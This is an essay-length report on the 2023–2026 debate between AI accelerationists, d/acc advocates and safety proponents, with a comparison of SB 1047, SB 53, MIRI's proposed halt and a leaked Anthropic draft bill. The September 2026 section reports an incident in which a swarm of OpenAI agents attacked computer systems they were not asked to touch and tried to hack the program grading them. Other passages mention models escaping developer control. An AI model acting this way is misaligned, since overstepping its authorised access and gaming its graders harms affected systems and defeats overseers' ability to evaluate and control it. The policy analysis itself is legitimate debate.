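Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear of concentrated power but thinks that spreading AI widely solves only half the problem. In November 2023 he published an essay introducing defensive acceleration (d/acc), in which the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), observed that d/acc combined ideas people often think are in tension.

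He illustrated this in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (January 2025), with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that detects the new virus. Hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine within weeks from open-source instructions, and filtered indoor air already slows the spread. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to make the disease die out. In a16z's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", his term for systems that provide safety without removing individual freedom.

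Buterin's objection to e/acc concerns places where attack is easier than defence. He grants that spreading power around may prevent the dictatorship accelerationists fear. But people would then live in constant danger from one another, until either a catastrophe happened or someone offered protection and stayed in charge permanently, which is the kind of tyranny decentralization was meant to prevent. He is just as critical of centralized safety, and cites Bostrom's freedom tag as its extreme form. "The center is often itself the source of risk", he writes, and points out that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic.

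Verdon probably gave his best answer on Manifold. He described a permanent contest between offence and defence, in which the remedy for a hostile AI is a better AI that strengthens computer networks and biological systems. If many people have systems of similar strength, he argued, none of them can dominate the rest. This is plausible for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the attacker's own tools to find and repair flaws first. It is much less plausible for an engineered virus, because having an equally capable AI does not make anyone immune. A balance of power also does not deter attackers nobody can identify or those who do not mind dying.

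AI safety researchers raised a different objection to d/acc, that good defences might take decades to build while superintelligence might arrive in about six years. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he received. His first response is to impose legal liability, mainly on users. He would also consider extending it to developers and the companies that offer AI as a service, who can afford to pay for large harms, and perhaps to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks.

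If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all of these chips or none. Consumer laptops would be exempt. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin again preferred such a "pause button", according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025).

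Verdon could reply that those three bodies are the kind of target he warns about. Anyone who took over all three could stop everyone's chips but could not exempt their own, which limits what they would gain. Even so, a few officials could halt most of the world's large-scale AI, and a state that made chips without the lock would escape the pause.

### The debate of March 2026

Verdon and Buterin argued for more than an hour and a half in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast that Andreessen's firm released on 25 March. Both nevertheless count concentrated power among AI's main dangers, favour open-source AI that people can run on their own machines, and accept liability for harm. Both also hope that humans will eventually merge with AI in some form. Buterin shares some of Verdon's distrust of the state. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe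 and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules.

Verdon and Buterin disagree about whether anyone can steer acceleration and how fast it should go. According to the news site Coinlive, Buterin said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human in all areas, would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worth having but a four-hundred-year delay was unacceptable, and he wondered whether humanity was able to choose the slower path. Verdon told Manifold in June that the United States and China would both secretly break any agreement to pause because each has too much to gain. Buterin partly agrees. He has written that attempts to hold technology back cannot work forever because whoever cheats gets ahead. That may be why the pause he proposes is short and relies on hardware rather than promises.

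Buterin and Verdon also want to protect different things. Buterin wants to preserve human agency, and he complains that decentralized acceleration has no good answer if humans as a whole lose power to AI. When Fridman raised a similar worry, Verdon replied that the market will domesticate AI as people domesticated wolves, because only useful systems get run. But Verdon's physics-based ethics gives humans no special place, and he said on Manifold that he was at peace with a future that includes machines wholly independent of humans.

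### Could markets concentrate AI anyway?

Verdon worries most about what governments and large companies would do together. Economies of scale could concentrate AI even if governments did nothing. Models generally improve when developers spend more on chips, data and electricity, so the richest companies can build the best systems and earn the money for the next ones. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and police, who could refuse to obey, but anyone who can buy obedient AI would need fewer of them. Regulation could reduce or increase this concentration of power. A pause covering every leading laboratory would let smaller rivals catch up, but one covering only half of them would help the other half pull ahead.

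In the essay *All Watched Over* (July 2026), an AI safety researcher worries that concentration of power could be the "default path". The title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan that inspired Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap computers in place of IBM's mainframes. AI has so far moved towards ever larger data centres instead.

The essay opposes rule by AI, even if the AI is kind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested, very tentatively, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding. To the researcher, this looks close to a benevolent dictatorship. The essay equally opposes letting only the government and a few laboratories have advanced AI. Soviet spies did exist in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was tracking terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance,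 but the researcher thinks neither threat justified the loss of freedom. The researcher concludes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence".

Verdon would agree with that sentence, but unlike Verdon, the researcher takes the risks of AI seriously and trusts democratic checks and balances, rather than markets alone, to spread its power. The essay does not explain how institutions would do this.

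Verdon had already answered much of this. He conceded to Fridman that AI favoured centralization at the time, but expected a correction as developers ran out of internet data and cheaper computing let AI learn in many places at once. He did not believe that one company would suddenly leap ahead, and noted that Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral had all become competitors to OpenAI. He also applied e/acc's old objection that central planners lack information to the idea of an AI ruler. He argued that a chief executive could not manage 10,000 people who all reported directly to her, even if she were an AI.

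The rivals are evidence against a single monopoly, but a handful of very expensive laboratories is still closer to the oligopoly Verdon fears than to his hope that "every kid in their mom's basement" will contribute to AI. When Fridman suggested that only one company might be able to build AGI, Verdon answered, "That's what we're trying to avoid", but this is a goal, not a reason to expect success. His point about information suggests that a central ruler would govern badly, but many dictators have stayed in power despite governing badly.

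He also told Manifold that he would rather rely on companies than on legislators, because badly run companies die out while badly run governments are much harder to get rid of. That is a good argument for competition, but it would no longer apply if one company won, because a badly run monopolist can also last a long time.

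## How much control AI safety rules would require, 2023 to 2026

Andreessen and Verdon both argued that a ban on advanced AI would need a state that controls every computer, but neither worked through a detailed proposal. *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, worked through one such proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

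Anderljung and colleagues see three obstacles to regulating the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies spread fast. They propose safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator able to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. The essay's author calls the three obstacles "synonyms for freedom" and recasts the worry about copies, for example, as a complaint that people have a First Amendment right to share machine learning. The author concludes that Anderljung and colleagues have independently decided that "total authoritarianism" is necessary.

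They proposed nothing like this, and the author partly concedes it, writing that a crackdown on AI and hardware companies "at least doesn't include normal users". The author thinks rules on AI output are far worse, because nobody can tell that output from ordinary people's writing and art, so enforcing the rules would mean policing both. The rest of the argument is a prediction that a state in control of the companies will later make them censor individuals, as the author believes happened with social media. That could happen, but licensing doesn't require it. The author has a better point about evidence. The harms in the 2023 paper were mostly hypothetical, and a regulator who may act on the possibility of harm alone has wide discretion.

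### Chips instead of computers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips as well as the maths and code that Andreessen wrote about. Those chips come from few places, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Besides the three companies Verdon worries about, two or three firms supply most of the memory that AI chips need, and probably only two or three factories run the process used to make most of the processors.

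Scher and colleagues say a data centre with 100,000 H100s (standard Nvidia AI chips) is also hard to hide because of its size and power use. They say intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

A government can find out who is training the newest models by watching a few companies and their suppliers, without monitoring people's laptops. This bottleneck worried bayeslord and Jezos in March 2023. It gives a state a lot of power over the industry, but it also removes the reason to search homes.

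The reply works for training models but much less well for controlling their use. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using released models, and would forbid only large modifications. They also warn that if running a model were itself dangerous, governments would have to control its use too, which would be more invasive.

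### Four sets of rules

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a cutoff called a compute threshold. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. Anthropic wanted legislators to drop enforcement before any harm occurred and focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*.

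Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in part that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. If he was right, an effective law would have to cover more models than SB 1047 did, which would weaken the chip-based reply.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them or pay a fine. Anthropic endorsed it, noting that it formalized what several leading companies already did and exempted smaller firms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states up to June 2026, with the most demanding bills failing and modest ones that mirrored industry practice becoming law. So far, American legislators have not moved from mild rules toward harsh ones, though two years is a short time to judge.

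The federal draft that Politico published on 16 October 2026 would do more. Its 37 pages do not name Anthropic, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

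To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

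| Measure | Who comes under watch | What they must disclose | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million; big cloud customers | Safety plan, audit reports, safety incidents | The attorney general could seek a court order; developers must be able to shut models down |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | No power to block a model; fines only |
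| MIRI's halt (2025) | Owners of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, chip makers, AI researchers | Location and transfer of chips; code and data for training above 10^22 operations | Ban on training above 10^24; American or Chinese inspectors can each refuse runs between 10^22 and 10^24 |
| Leaked Anthropic draft (2026) | Developers above 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Safety plans, incidents, outside evaluations every 180 days | One federal court can suspend a model, at first for 45 days |

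Three of the four measures leave private citizens and small startups almost entirely alone. Safety advocates attacked the Anthropic draft for restraining the government too much. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

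Many critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that sets licensing requirements for outside evaluators. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch", an understandable concern after the June export controls. Whatever the motive, a leading AI safety company drafted a bill that makes it hard for officials to stop a model, which people planning a dictatorship would be unlikely to do.

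### Where the accusation fits

Some terms of MIRI's plan would impose the kind of control accelerationists describe, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, states would register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a declared facility if it was not already in one. Owners would keep their property, but inspectors would monitor its use, and an international body would have to approve transfers in advance.

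Under the strictest form of licensing, anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to hand over all the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be banned. Many current products would break that ban, since between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

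The limits on research go further, because they apply to people. The agreement would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish such work if officials classed it as prohibited. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they worked. According to a footnote, governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

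The number of people affected by a research ban would depend on which research officials prohibit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the main conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, but millions of people know the basics. If waiting seemed dangerous, the head of the international body could immediately change which research is banned, for thirty days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers comply.

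*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*, a blog post from July 2025, had already called an earlier MIRI paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". The post's alternatives, which include private certification, liability insurance and personal AI guardians, are voluntary, so they would not stop a developer who declined to take part. The post also concedes that central control works faster in an acute crisis.

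Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology on Earth. This is a serious reply, but it is hard to reconcile with MIRI's main argument that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey anyone. MIRI believes the likely alternative to inspections is extinction, and people who doubt that will mainly see the plan's drawbacks, such as giving the Chinese government a veto over training runs in America. The plan offers narrow powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Libertarians will not be reassured by the precedent Scher and colleagues cite for the monitoring, which is the American government's existing surveillance, including of its own people.

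### A capability that gets cheaper every year

MIRI wants to stop research because further progress could bring the computation needed for dangerous capabilities below MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a requirement of 10^26 operations today would fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years and drop below the ceiling a little over a year later.

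The result depends heavily on the rate. Ho and colleagues' range is a halving every 5 to 14 months, and the table also includes a much faster case. The table's last column shows how long the run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, based on MIRI's figure of 7.3 days for 10^22 operations.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
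|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 34 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7 years |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 6.8 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 10 times (illustrative) | 10^23 | 73 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

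A permanent ban on the capability must therefore cover smaller and more common machines every year. Scher and colleagues say that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so would not be morally desirable. They would halt the research to prevent this. A permanent ban would require policing either researchers now or home computers later, so Andreessen's and Verdon's warnings fit it far better than SB 53.

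A rule that covers only the newest frontier models avoids this problem. Legislators can raise its threshold as the leading models grow, so that it always covers the same handful of companies. The drawback is that last year's capabilities spread to everyone. That may be acceptable for a hacking tool if defenders get a year's head start to repair their software, but not for one of Bostrom's black balls, which would be just as deadly a year later.

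MIRI's plan has probably become harder to carry out since publication. Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training. A year later, Dario Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically accelerated progress. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were being used for.

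### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned, in a thread viewed more than 173 million times, that AI could destroy humanity. Four days later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His two reasons were AI's part in building new AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident hurt no one and did little damage, but it was the kind of real event that critics in 2023 had said was missing.

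Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

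He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The lawyer Preston Byrne replied the next day in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026). He notes that Anthropic may slow down whenever it likes, but that Amodei wants regulation, and therefore state coercion, for companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Byrne compares the evaluators to the private groups that once monitored social media. His main example is an advertising alliance that, according to the House Judiciary Committee, used its collective power to influence what Twitter removed. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Byrne answers that American law generally protects writing software as speech, whereas nobody has a constitutional right to commit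 accounting fraud.

Byrne is right that the plan ends in compulsion. The comparison with social media is weaker, because evaluators who inspect training methods and security do not decide what the public may post. The comparison would be much stronger if evaluators began grading a model's political answers. Byrne also says one could just as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its model weights, so that everyone had an AI for self-defence, but that would also be state coercion.

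Reason's Matthew Petti made a broader objection on 22 September. He argued that would-be regulators, including the industry's own leaders, want to keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He said a ban on uncontrolled research, "enforced through tyrannical means", would leave the public without an understanding of AI or the tools to defend against it. As evidence of the movement's real aims, he cited *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known safety researchers. In the happier one, the American president takes control of all the laboratories and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. It is revealing that safety researchers imagined this as the good outcome, but it is still a scenario. Petti's charge of tyranny applies much more to MIRI's research ban than to Amodei's evaluators. His point about monopoly does apply to Amodei, whose second step would have the leading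 companies agree on the pace among themselves, which is the kind of coordination challenged in the subscribers' lawsuit.

Each side accused the other of being a paid campaign. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by Model Republic, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult. Each spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm or to political groups such as Leading the Future, which the AI industry supports. But Johnston searched for accounts that were already pushing these arguments, so his data can't establish whether anyone organized them. An honest reaction to a viral thread would also produce a sudden spike. He found that people with no known industry ties also posted heavily, and he grants that the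 groups warning about AI are well funded too.

Amodei has more at stake than most. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants regulation but does not think the industry should police itself. Anthropic was also in court against the Pentagon when it published its policy framework in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Byrne also has a stake, since he represents clients who are fighting foreign internet regulators.

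In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants the law to set "speed limits" that prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. This is a development limit, though a much milder one than MIRI's. Enforcing it would require seeing how much of a laboratory's research its own models were doing, which is more than SB 53 requires any company to reveal.
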